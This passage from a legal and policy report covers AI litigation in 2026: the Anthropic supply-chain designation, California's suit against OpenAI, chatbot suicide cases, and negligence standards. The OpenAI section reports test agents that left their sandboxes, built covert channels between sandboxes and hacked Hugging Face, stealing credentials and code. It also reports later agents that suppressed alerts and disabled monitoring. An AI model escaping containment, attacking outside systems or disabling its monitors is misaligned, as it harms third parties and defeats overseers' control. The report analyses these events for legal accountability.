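Lin found direct evidence of retaliation in statements by department officials. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memo that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic had become "increasingly hostile" in the press. The two limits had been in place for two years, and nobody in the department had recorded a supply chain concern until the dispute became public.

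Once a company shows that its speech was a substantial motive for the government's action, the government has to prove that it would have done the same anyway. Lin held that it had not proved this. Michael's email of 4 March particularly damaged the department's case because it suggested that the department was close to signing a new contract with Anthropic, which officials who feared sabotage would be unlikely to do. Lin inferred that the department was willing to make a deal quietly after punishing Anthropic in public.

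The D.C. Circuit found no causal link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without retaliation, and the department had kept negotiating after the company published articles calling for limits. The department acted only when Anthropic rejected "all lawful uses". In its April order, the court had already identified the refusal as "the impetus for the determination", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026).

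The timing fits both accounts, because Amodei's statement on 26 February was both a public criticism and a refusal of the contract, and the punishment came a day later. The scope of the measures points more towards retaliation. A contract dispute can explain why the department wanted Claude out of its own systems, but it can't easily explain why a company that makes boots for the army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department. Lin's finding of retaliation is easier to defend because she was judging that wider ban as well as the exclusion from the department's systems.

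### The missing hearing

The Fifth Amendment generally requires the government to give notice and a chance to respond before it takes away a protected interest. Lin held that Anthropic had such an interest because the designation both damaged its reputation and took away its right to compete for government work. She relied partly on an August ruling by the D.C. Circuit in favour of Hesai, which the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company".

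A hearing could have made a difference, because Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to installed models. Lin saw no emergency that justified acting before a hearing. In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic pointed out that the department wanted to keep using Claude for up to six months while banning contractors from using it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

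The D.C. Circuit majority held that a chance to object afterwards was enough because the department had a legitimate need to act quickly. Section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, normally requires notice before an agency acts, but it makes an exception for an "urgent national security interest", which Hegseth had invoked. The department could also argue that it had to start replacing Claude immediately because the work would take months. That better explains why it would start early than why officials couldn't first spend a few days hearing from the company.

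The majority doubted that the designation had harmed Anthropic much, noting that the company's valuation had reportedly risen above $900 billion. Lin gave little weight to similar evidence because the growth came after her injunction had blocked the broadest measures. Anthropic had estimated that those measures would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", and more than a hundred business customers had contacted it with concerns.

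### What remains in force

Section 3252 gave Hegseth no power to stop contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic, as Just Security also explained. The government conceded in court that he had no statutory basis for that order but would not agree to an injunction against it. Lin's ruling permanently blocks the order and the section 3252 designation. It also bars the agencies that carried out Trump's directive from enforcing it, though they can still choose another supplier for lawful reasons.

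Anthropic lost some of its claims before Lin. She rejected its claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by issuing the directive, and ruled against the company on some claims involving agencies that had taken no action or only temporary steps.

The D.C. Circuit's ruling leaves the section 4713 exclusion in place, so the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and require contractors not to use it for department work. But the ruling itself doesn't add a ban to any contract. The National Law Review explains that the ban reaches contractors through a standard procurement clause, changes to individual contracts and requests to certify that they don't use Anthropic's products.

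That clause covers products used "as part of the performance of the contract", which is hard to apply to shared software. A contractor might use Claude in a personnel system that serves both military and civilian projects. Some contractors may drop Anthropic entirely to avoid arguing about such cases, which would partly recreate the boycott that Lin struck down.

On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. The Clearinghouse still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. A rehearing would let all the court's active judges reconsider the panel's reading of "manipulate". If the court declines, Anthropic can ask the Supreme Court to take the case.

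The government's appeal against Lin's preliminary injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court that covers California, while both sides waited for the D.C. Circuit to rule. The Ninth Circuit does not appear to have reviewed Lin's final ruling by early December 2026. If it upheld her finding of retaliation, two appeals courts would disagree about the motive behind closely related decisions by the same official, which might make the Supreme Court more likely to step in.

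### The government as a customer

An ordinary business that dislikes Anthropic's terms can negotiate or buy from someone else. The Department of War could do the same, and Lin's ruling expressly preserved its right to choose a different AI vendor through lawful means, according to MeriTalk. Amodei had offered to help with the transition. But Hegseth's broader measures used the government's buying power to turn other customers against Anthropic.

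In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential supplier reserves control over lawful uses. He works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, and filed a brief supporting the government in the D.C. Circuit. The uncertainty he describes is a good reason to reject a contract with such terms, but it doesn't show that the supplier is a saboteur or that its other customers should leave.

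Hegseth's January memorandum is an example of a large buyer making rules without legislation. It set one term for every AI company that wanted a department contract. A developer could refuse the term by giving up the work, but a company that depended on military revenue would have had a strong reason to accept, and the supply chain designation made the consequences of refusing much worse.

Anthropic's competitors appear to have been more willing to accept the Pentagon's terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the department had many other vendors that had never raised the same concerns. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban on Anthropic. In an internal memo published by The Information, Amodei dismissed a "safety layer" in that deal as "safety theater". Lin's order quotes the memo but does not set out OpenAI's terms. If officials followed the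 January memorandum, the agreement allows any lawful use, perhaps with technical safeguards. Amodei was describing a rival during a dispute, so his account is weak evidence of how well those safeguards work.

Anthropic kept both limits and continued to work with parts of the government. Lin cited April news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Department of War, had begun deploying Anthropic's Mythos model. The courts have not decided whether the military should be free to use AI for mass surveillance or autonomous killing. Congress could restrict either use by statute, and an "all lawful uses" clause would then no longer permit it, whichever company supplied the model.

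## California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 under two general laws that long predate frontier AI. The Unfair Competition Law forbids dishonest and harmful business practices. Public nuisance law lets the state stop conduct that endangers or disturbs a community, such as polluting a river. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI under these laws to change how it tests its models. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the case as the first a state has filed over the models' cyberattacks. No court has ruled on his claims.

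### The attack and the warnings before it

OpenAI tests experimental models in sandboxes, computing environments that are supposed to be cut off from the internet and from each other. During the tests the models run as agents, which work through long tasks without a person directing each step. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, has pieced together what went wrong, largely from the company's later disclosures:

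- **May:** Agents in separate sandboxes began exchanging messages on an improvised board. An OpenAI team noticed but did not understand the significance.
- **27 June:** Staff linked suspicious activity to a cyber evaluation, but advised that stopping it "was not required".
- **4 July:** Agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it, which happened to wipe the message board.
- **7 July:** OpenAI resumed the evaluations, and the agents soon found another way to communicate.
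- **The following weekend:** About 700 of roughly 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face over two and a half days.
- **21 July:** OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

The agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers, stole credentials and copied private code. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models had done this, and by then Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. OpenAI has acknowledged that the monitors it uses to read a model's written reasoning did not run on these evaluations.

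The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges a wider pattern in which OpenAI's agents also broke into software databases, public information websites and foreign government databases holding health records. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. International Business Times UK points out that these are self-reported cases, not confirmed cyberattacks.

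### Which safety statements the state calls deceptive

The Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. Each word is a separate ground, so the state needs to prove only one to win.

A practice is fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. The state doesn't have to prove that anyone relied on a false statement or lost money because of it. Bonta objects to OpenAI's assurances that it monitored its models robustly, tested them in sandboxes strong enough to hold them, and applied appropriate safeguards throughout development. He also alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies.

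The best-known precedent OpenAI would have to overcome is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which California's Supreme Court allowed a lawsuit to proceed over Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories. The court held that factual claims a company makes to potential customers about its own operations can be commercial speech, which has less constitutional protection than political speech. OpenAI could reply that it wrote its safety posts for researchers and policymakers as a contribution to public debate. Nike made a similar argument and lost 4–3.

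The exact wording of each assurance will matter a lot. A claim such as "We monitor every agent during testing" would have been false in July, while one such as "We are committed to careful monitoring" is much harder to disprove. The state's evidence of a gap in monitoring looks strong because OpenAI has admitted it, but a judge still has to find a public statement that a reasonable reader would have taken as a promise to monitor tests like these.

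According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also notes that OpenAI reported in October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. This suggests that the problem outlasted the company's first repairs, which matters when a judge decides whether an order is still necessary, though it doesn't show that OpenAI's statements before July were false.

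### Unfair and unlawful testing

California courts have used several tests for an "unfair" practice in consumer cases. A common one weighs the harm a practice causes against its usefulness. The state's best facts are probably the warnings in May and June and OpenAI's decision to resume testing on 7 July, which support Bonta's claim that the attack was "entirely foreseeable".

His complaint that OpenAI deliberately removes safeguards from experimental models is weaker, because tests for dangerous capabilities need models that rarely refuse. Such tests can be worth the risk if the sandbox contains the model and someone is monitoring it. It is harder for OpenAI to explain why the sandbox failed and nobody was monitoring the model.

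Under the "unlawful" ground, the state treats a violation of another law as unfair competition. The state alleges that OpenAI let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission, including non-public parts of Australian government websites in June. California's computer crime statute is an obvious law to use, but most of its offences require the offender to act knowingly. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have ordered an attack, so the state would probably have to argue that the company knew enough by late June to be responsible for what its agents did next.

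### Old law instead of SB 53

The complaint's caption cites only the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, not SB 53, California's law on frontier developers' safety frameworks. A caption need not list every law a plaintiff uses, so the state could still use an SB 53 violation to show an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. News reports on the complaint don't mention such a claim.

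Bonta has not publicly explained why he relied on general law and left out the specific law. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) quotes him as telling reporters that AI is subject to the same simple rule as "a car or a toy", which is not to build or test dangerous things without proper safeguards. That explains only why general law can apply to AI.

California may have chosen not to sue under SB 53 partly because the law lets the attorney general seek a penalty but not an order to change how a company runs its tests. A claim under SB 53 would also have depended largely on OpenAI's own compliance framework. Not For Private Gain says the framework mostly covers models OpenAI has released, while the attack came from internal testing. The case might therefore have turned into a dispute about what OpenAI had promised, as happened with GPT-5.3-Codex.

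Money is an unlikely reason, because SB 53's maximum penalty per violation is 400 times that of the Unfair Competition Law.

### Testing as a public nuisance

California's nuisance statutes date from 1872. They cover anything that harms health or obstructs the free use of property. A nuisance is public if it affects a whole community or a considerable number of people. In *People ex rel. Gallo v. Acuna* (1997), the state's Supreme Court explained that the interference must be substantial and unreasonable, meaning that its harm outweighs its social usefulness.

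Bonta argues that OpenAI's testing meets this standard because it threatens businesses, public institutions and anyone else who depends on the internet. According to the complaint, a future loss of control could endanger almost any product that uses a computer system or an internet connection.

The number of people affected may be the hardest part to prove. The known attacks reached a limited set of organisations, and a judge may hesitate to treat a risk to everybody as a present interference with a considerable number of people. The state can answer that many companies build software on code hosted on platforms like Hugging Face, so one break-in could spread widely.

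Courts have also disagreed about how broadly nuisance law should apply. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a California appeals court held paint manufacturers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes decades earlier, when they knew it was dangerous, and they had to pay into a fund to remove it. But in 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court refused to apply nuisance law to a company's marketing of opioids, fearing that almost any harmful product could become a nuisance. The Oklahoma ruling doesn't bind California judges. *ConAgra* helps Bonta more, although lead paint was already in people's homes, while OpenAI's experiments are dangerous only when something gets out.

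### How a judge could write testing rules

A judge who finds a violation can issue an injunction that turns a very general law into detailed instructions. In *Acuna*, for example, San Jose asked for an order against named members of a street gang that had taken over a small neighbourhood. Nuisance law doesn't mention gangs, and standing on a pavement with a friend is normally legal. But the court upheld an order that banned the gang members from appearing together in public in a four-block area, because their gatherings there had created the nuisance.

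Bonta wants to do something similar to OpenAI's research. He is asking the court to:

- stop the practices that violate the law and make OpenAI develop and test its models safely;
- require monitoring systems and secure testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026);
- order OpenAI to abate the nuisance, meaning to remove the danger;
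- make OpenAI return money or property it gained through unfair competition and give up any profits from it;
- impose civil penalties.

An order that only told OpenAI to act "safely" would be too vague to enforce. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a federal appeals court threw out a Federal Trade Commission order that told a medical laboratory to maintain a "reasonable" data security programme, because the order didn't make clear what would comply. The ruling isn't binding in California, but OpenAI could cite it. An enforceable order would need more concrete terms, such as forbidding OpenAI from running a cyber evaluation unless a working monitor covers every agent, or requiring staff to stop a test within a fixed time after an agent reaches the internet.

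To change such an order, OpenAI would have to persuade the judge or win on appeal, whereas it can amend its Preparedness Framework itself. Intentionally violating an injunction under the Unfair Competition Law carries a penalty of up to $6,000 per violation, and each day of a continuing violation counts separately. The court can also hold the company in contempt.

Judges have little experience with AI testing, so they would depend on each side's experts. The parties could also negotiate a settlement and ask the judge to approve it. OpenAI would again have helped write its own rule, but this time a court could enforce it.

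An order would bind only OpenAI. Other developers would probably study it, since the attorney general could seek the same terms from them. But a trial judge's ruling does not set precedent in California, so setting one would require an appeal.

### How much OpenAI might pay

The Unfair Competition Law sets a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation but doesn't define a violation, so the total depends heavily on what the judge counts as one. The state wants the penalty from each of the two defendants, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the company the foundation controls.

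| If each violation is | Number | Maximum for one defendant | Maximum for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| A loss of control that OpenAI reported | 80 | $200,000 | $400,000 |
| An agent that took part in the Hugging Face attack | 700 | $1.75 million | $3.5 million |
| An action by an agent during that attack | 17,000 | $42.5 million | $85 million |

The last row, which uses Not For Private Gain's figure for the number of actions, is the least likely of the three, because one attack can contain thousands of trivial steps and the judge can set a penalty well below $2,500. The judge must consider how serious the misconduct was, how long it lasted, whether it was wilful and how much the defendant can afford.

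Penalties for deceptive statements could add up to a much larger total. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), California sued over misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants. The courts counted individual communications, such as brochures, as violations of the Unfair Competition Law and a related law on false advertising. At $1,250 per violation, the penalties came to about $302 million after an appeal. To count violations in a similar way, Bonta would need evidence of how many people received OpenAI's assurances.

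Even $85 million would be a small sum for OpenAI. Having to give up profits might cost it more, but it earned no direct profit from an experimental model it never sold. An order that slows or restricts testing could easily matter more to the company than any of these payments.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told NPR that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. He said OpenAI had cooperated with the attorney general and would continue to. The company also points to its published technical reports and stronger safeguards. Reuters noted that in September OpenAI adopted a framework for disclosing such incidents even when it isn't sure they are significant.

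Anthropic and Meta also found that their models had broken into outside systems. This gives OpenAI little legal defence, because prosecutors may generally choose which violator to sue first. Bonta may also sue others, since he announced in September that he was examining Anthropic, according to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* (2026).

The comparison could help OpenAI in a narrower way. If careful competitors used similar sandboxes and suffered similar escapes, OpenAI can argue that its precautions were normal for the industry in July. The state would then point to the warnings OpenAI received in May and June. Evidence that such escapes are common would also make it harder to call the next one unforeseeable.

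The two sides also disagree about cooperation. Bonta's office announced a formal investigation in September and then served OpenAI with a subpoena. The state alleges that it received little more than public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI did tell the state that there had been more than 80 incidents, a higher figure than any it had published, according to NPR. That disclosure shows some cooperation, but it also gives the state an example of something OpenAI had not told the public.

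To get an injunction, Bonta has to show that the problem is likely to happen again. OpenAI's pauses and new safeguards support its case on this point, but the October report about disabled monitoring weakens it. As of early December, no answer from OpenAI or ruling appears to be public. Defendants in California normally have 30 days to respond after receiving a complaint.

### The 2025 agreement on OpenAI's structure

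Bonta already had an enforceable agreement with OpenAI about who makes the company's safety decisions. In 2025 OpenAI, which a nonprofit controls, wanted to turn its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public mission alongside profit. Bonta could have challenged the plan because California's attorney general supervises charitable assets in the state. He agreed not to object, subject to the conditions in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October.

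On safety and security, the company's board may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' returns. The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit and effectively has the right to approve the company's actions on safety. It can halt a release even if the model is below the risk thresholds that would normally block its release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the company's board.

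OpenAI also agreed to make senior staff available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. The nonprofit must give 21 days' notice before it consents to certain major changes, such as a new mission or a change of control, and the attorney general can hire experts to review them at the nonprofit's expense.

A San Francisco court settles disputes about the agreement and neither side can end it alone, so it is much firmer than the Preparedness Framework. But the agreement sets no penalties and no standards for sandboxes or monitoring. It also requires only advance notice, not Bonta's consent, for material changes to the committee's authority. He could still argue that removing the committee's power to halt releases would break OpenAI's promise to preserve that power.

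Kolter has testified that the committee twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model and met no resistance. Not For Private Gain finds this encouraging but doubts that the committee can supervise the company closely. Its members are part-time, and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff. As of September, Kolter was still the only director who served solely on the nonprofit's board, though the agreement required at least one more by late October. It is not publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the warnings in May and June.

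Bonta's main accusation is that OpenAI put growth ahead of safety, which sounds like a breach of this agreement. But to prove a breach, he would need evidence of the board's reasoning, because an engineer could carelessly restart an evaluation too soon without any director having weighed profit against safety. The agreement does not block the lawsuit, because both sides kept their rights in other cases.

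Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, obtained similar conditions. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists requirements that two directors serve only the nonprofit and that OpenAI give advance notice of significant governance changes. Delaware's attorney general could therefore also object if OpenAI weakened these arrangements.

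### Other investigations, and who can sue before more harm occurs

Several other attorneys general have said publicly that they are investigating breaches involving OpenAI's models, according to Reuters. Eight states are also suing the company over harm to ChatGPT users. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September. Axios reported that the FTC's investigation began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack.

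The FTC can act against a practice likely to cause substantial injury before the injury happens. It usually can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice, so it obtains an order or a settlement and seeks penalties if the company breaks it. An FTC order could cover the same testing practices as Bonta's injunction and apply the same terms to several developers.

California law similarly lets the attorney general act early. He sues on the public's behalf, so he doesn't have to show that he or anyone else has lost money. If he asked for an order before trial and showed that he would probably win, the judge would normally presume that the risk to the public outweighed the harm to OpenAI. The California Supreme Court adopted that presumption in *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983) for governments enforcing laws that expressly allow injunctions, as the Unfair Competition Law does.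 OpenAI could rebut the presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

Private plaintiffs face stricter rules. Since 2004, they have been able to sue under the Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property because of the practice they are challenging. They can sue over a public nuisance only if it has injured them in a way that it has not injured the general public. In federal court, a plaintiff who fears a future injury must usually show that it is imminent.

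These rules could be a serious obstacle for Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy group. Days before Bonta sued, the group and other nonprofits asked a court to make OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceX pause AI development, according to Sostav, a Russian trade site that cited MediaPost. Hugging Face could show an injury much more easily, because OpenAI's agents have already broken into its systems. A hospital that only fears a similar attack would probably have to wait for an attorney general to act.

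## Lawsuits over chatbot harm and training data

Families who blame a chatbot for a death and authors whose books a developer copied can already show the kind of injury that a suit for damages requires. No case of either kind against a frontier developer appears to have reached a jury verdict by early December 2026, but companies have changed their products and paid large sums.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

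Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's developer, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google, which had supplied the company with computing power.

The defendants in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025) asked the court to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual claims are true and decides only whether they would add up to a valid legal claim. Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go ahead in her order of 21 May.

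The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment barred the whole suit because users have a right to receive a chatbot's words. Conway agreed that the company could assert its users' rights, but was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The Supreme Court has protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. Conway thought the defendants had compared chatbots to such games without explaining what the two had in common.

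The defendants also argued that Character.AI was a service, not a product, which would defeat Garcia's product liability claims. Courts generally don't treat words or ideas as products, so Judge Conway separated the app's design from its content. Garcia could bring product claims over the lack of age checks, the missing tools for reporting problems and the programming that made characters imitate human mannerisms, but not over the ideas the characters expressed.

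Conway also let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component. In *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, law professor Goldman worries that any company supplying a model for someone else's app could be liable for harm the app causes. He thinks words strung together are obviously speech. He also rejects the distinction between design and content, arguing that nobody can describe a defect in an app without describing what the app does.

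His objection is stronger for an app's human mannerisms, which consist largely of words, than for a missing age check. Goldman replies that an app can't be defective for lacking age checks, because the First Amendment stops the government from requiring them. The Supreme Court weakened that reply a month after Conway's order, when it upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), though the reasoning may not extend to chatbots.

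Character Technologies asked for permission to appeal early, which defendants in federal court don't get automatically, according to the free-speech group FIRE's case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The case ended before an appeal could go ahead. In January 2026, Character Technologies and Google agreed to settle five families' suits, including Garcia's, according to The Daily Record's *Google and chatbot start-up Character move to settle teen suicide lawsuits* (2026). Conway dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the deal or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

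The companies did not disclose the settlement terms, and the court filings contain no admission of liability (Nolan, 2026, *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*). No court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Setzer's death. Other judges may follow Conway's reasoning or ignore it.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matt and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam and helped him plan his death. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's systems allegedly detected how serious the conversations had become but did not end them.

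OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. In November 2025 it told the court that the chatbot had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had shown risk factors for years before using it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also argued that he had misused ChatGPT and broken OpenAI's terms of service, which forbid asking for advice about self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had used ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act", according to Thubron's *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT*.

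*Raine* is one of 12 cases that the San Francisco court coordinated in February 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) describes eight of them, five of which concern deaths. Coordination puts the cases before one judge, whose preliminary rulings could affect them all.

One such ruling could decide whether ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI has described it as a "software based service", according to The National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If the judge agreed, the product liability claims would fail but the negligence claims could continue, because a service provider can be careless too. The cases were still pending in the autumn, and the court does not appear to have ruled on the merits of *Raine* by early December.

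### The states' suits over ChatGPT

On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI. Its attorney general, James Uthmeier, accuses the company and Sam Altman personally of negligence and deceptive business practices, according to SiliconANGLE's *Florida AG sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026). The 83-page complaint links ChatGPT to suicides and to a mass shooting at Florida State University. Uthmeier had already opened a criminal investigation into ChatGPT's possible role in that shooting, according to Benesch's *AI Reporter* (2026).

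Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the states filed separately but used the same outside lawyers and long identical passages. Their main claim is that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe when it was harmful, especially to children. They also accuse it of collecting children's data without proper consent. Iowa adds a claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents, and that claim overlaps with California's nuisance suit over the Hugging Face attack.

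The states cite OpenAI's voluntary promises as evidence of deception, including a pledge to devote a larger share of its computing power to safety research, which they say it never fulfilled. The pledge carried no legal penalty when OpenAI made it, but if a judge finds that the pledge misled consumers, the company may have to pay under an ordinary consumer protection law.

Judges in nine states could now rule differently on the same product. OpenAI would then have to follow the strictest order everywhere or run different versions of ChatGPT in different states. It could also settle with all nine states. Bernard and Hendrix point out that many of the claims resemble those Meta settled with states in August 2026 over teenagers' use of social media.

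### Did the lawsuits change the products?

Several safety features appeared soon after a lawsuit, but other pressures were building at the same time.

| Date | Product change | What came just before |
|---|---|---|
| By August 2024 | Character.AI's app no longer has an age rating of 12 and over | Setzer's death in February, but no lawsuit yet |
| October 2024 | Character.AI announces suicide-prevention resources | Garcia sues the same day |
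| 26 August 2025 | OpenAI publishes plans for stronger safeguards | The Raines sue the same day |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI launches parental controls | *Raine*, an FTC inquiry and a Senate hearing |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI announces a ban on open-ended chats for under-18s | More lawsuits, the FTC inquiry and a new California law |

*Raine* probably affected when OpenAI acted. In its August post, the company said recent "heartbreaking cases" had led it to describe its plans earlier than it had intended. Five weeks later, it launched parental controls that let parents link their account to a teenager's and set limits. OpenAI had probably started designing the controls before the suit, so the suit may have sped up the launch without being the reason for it.

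Thubron goes further and attributes several changes to the lawsuit, including a rule that ChatGPT may not discuss suicide with under-18s, but he gives no evidence beyond the timing. He also notes that OpenAI relaxed some restrictions on mental health conversations a month later, which suggests the company was still weighing safety against usefulness while the suit continued.

The effect of litigation on Character.AI's ban is harder to isolate. The company announced the ban two weeks after Governor Newsom signed SB 243, which requires companion chatbots to have procedures for dealing with suicidal users and lets injured users sue for at least $1,000 per violation. The lawsuits had also added to the political pressure, since Garcia and Matt Raine both testified at the Senate hearing in September 2025.

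The rules of evidence make it easier for a company to improve a product while a suit is pending. Federal and California courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the defendant was negligent. Without that rule, OpenAI's lawyers might have advised it to delay parental controls until after the trial.

### How a court decides what care was reasonable

A plaintiff who sues for negligence has to prove four things:

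1. **Duty.** The developer had to take care to avoid harming people in the victim's position.
2. **Breach.** It took less care than a reasonable developer would have.
3. **Causation.** The harm would not have happened otherwise, and it was a foreseeable kind of harm.
4. **Damage.** Someone suffered a loss for which the law gives compensation.

A judge decides whether the defendant owed a duty, and a jury usually decides the rest of the claim. Conway held that Character Technologies owed a duty because releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the company could control. OpenAI denies that it owed such a duty in a federal suit over the Florida State shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

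Causation is especially hard to establish with AI because nobody can predict exactly what a model will do. In *Acting with AI*, Yao (2026) notes that courts could instead ask whether the general kind of failure was foreseeable, but he doubts that this would settle how to divide the blame between a developer and a user. California's AB 316 prevents developers from escaping liability simply by arguing that the AI acted autonomously.

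A court needs a standard of care to decide whether there was a breach. An industry's usual practice is good evidence of what is reasonable, but it isn't conclusive. The classic authority is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of two tugs towing coal barges up the Atlantic coast in March 1928. Two of the barges sank in a storm off New Jersey. Other tugs had heard radio forecasts of the storm and taken shelter, but neither of these two had a working radio.

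Tug owners did not generally supply radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand still held the owners in this case responsible. He reasoned that a whole industry may be too slow to adopt an available device, and that a suitable radio was cheap and fairly reliable.

In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), Hand turned this reasoning into a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

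B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose a developer could prevent a certain kind of attack by its agents with a monitor costing $2 million a year. Without the monitor, there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that does $500 million of damage. The expected loss is $5 million, so a developer that skips the monitor is negligent. Real cases rarely come with such clear numbers, and juries in California are simply asked what a reasonably careful company would have done.

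A developer could cite its safety framework, or NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, to show that it did what careful companies do. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a jury could still find the whole industry's frameworks too weak. If someone harmed by an unmonitored agent sued, the jury could weigh the cost of monitoring against the damage, even if no developer had been monitoring its agents.

### Do voluntary standards already have legal force?

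*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) argues that voluntary AI standards already carry legal force in the United States through negligence law. It relies on the tugboat case, which shows that courts look for reasonable practice, not merely common practice. A court can use a framework like NIST's to help identify reasonable practice, even though no statute requires anyone to follow the framework.

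The argument is plausible, but as of early December 2026 no court appears to have relied on NIST's framework or a developer's safety framework to find an AI developer negligent. Most of the cases haven't reached the stage where a court would do so. For a ready-made standard, the chatbot plaintiffs have mostly turned to criminal law. In four of the eight cases The Volokh Conspiracy describes, the plaintiffs rely on California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide. The plaintiff in Garcia relied on a Florida law against sexual conduct with children online.

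The frameworks also don't cover the harm in these cases. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no threshold for a chatbot that harms a user's mental health. It does cover cyberattacks, so it would be much more relevant if Hugging Face sued over the July attack. NIST's framework is broader, but it sets no minimum standard, so a plaintiff would struggle to prove that a company had fallen short.

OpenAI's own rules for how ChatGPT should behave are more useful to the Raines. In an amended complaint in October 2025, they alleged that the company had weakened its rules on suicide and self-harm before Adam's death, replacing an instruction to refuse such conversations with one to continue them. If they can prove this, a jury might conclude that OpenAI knew of a safer approach and abandoned it. But many courts refuse to treat a company's internal rules as the standard of care, because that would punish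 companies for setting high standards.

"Legal force" therefore seems too strong a term for NIST's framework. A jury could hold a developer liable even if it had followed the framework completely, or excuse a developer that had never read it. The law requires developers to take reasonable care, and the framework is only evidence of what that means.

### Bartz v. Anthropic

The authors' lawsuits depend on fair use, the rule that allows some copying without permission. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied, and the effect on the market for the original.

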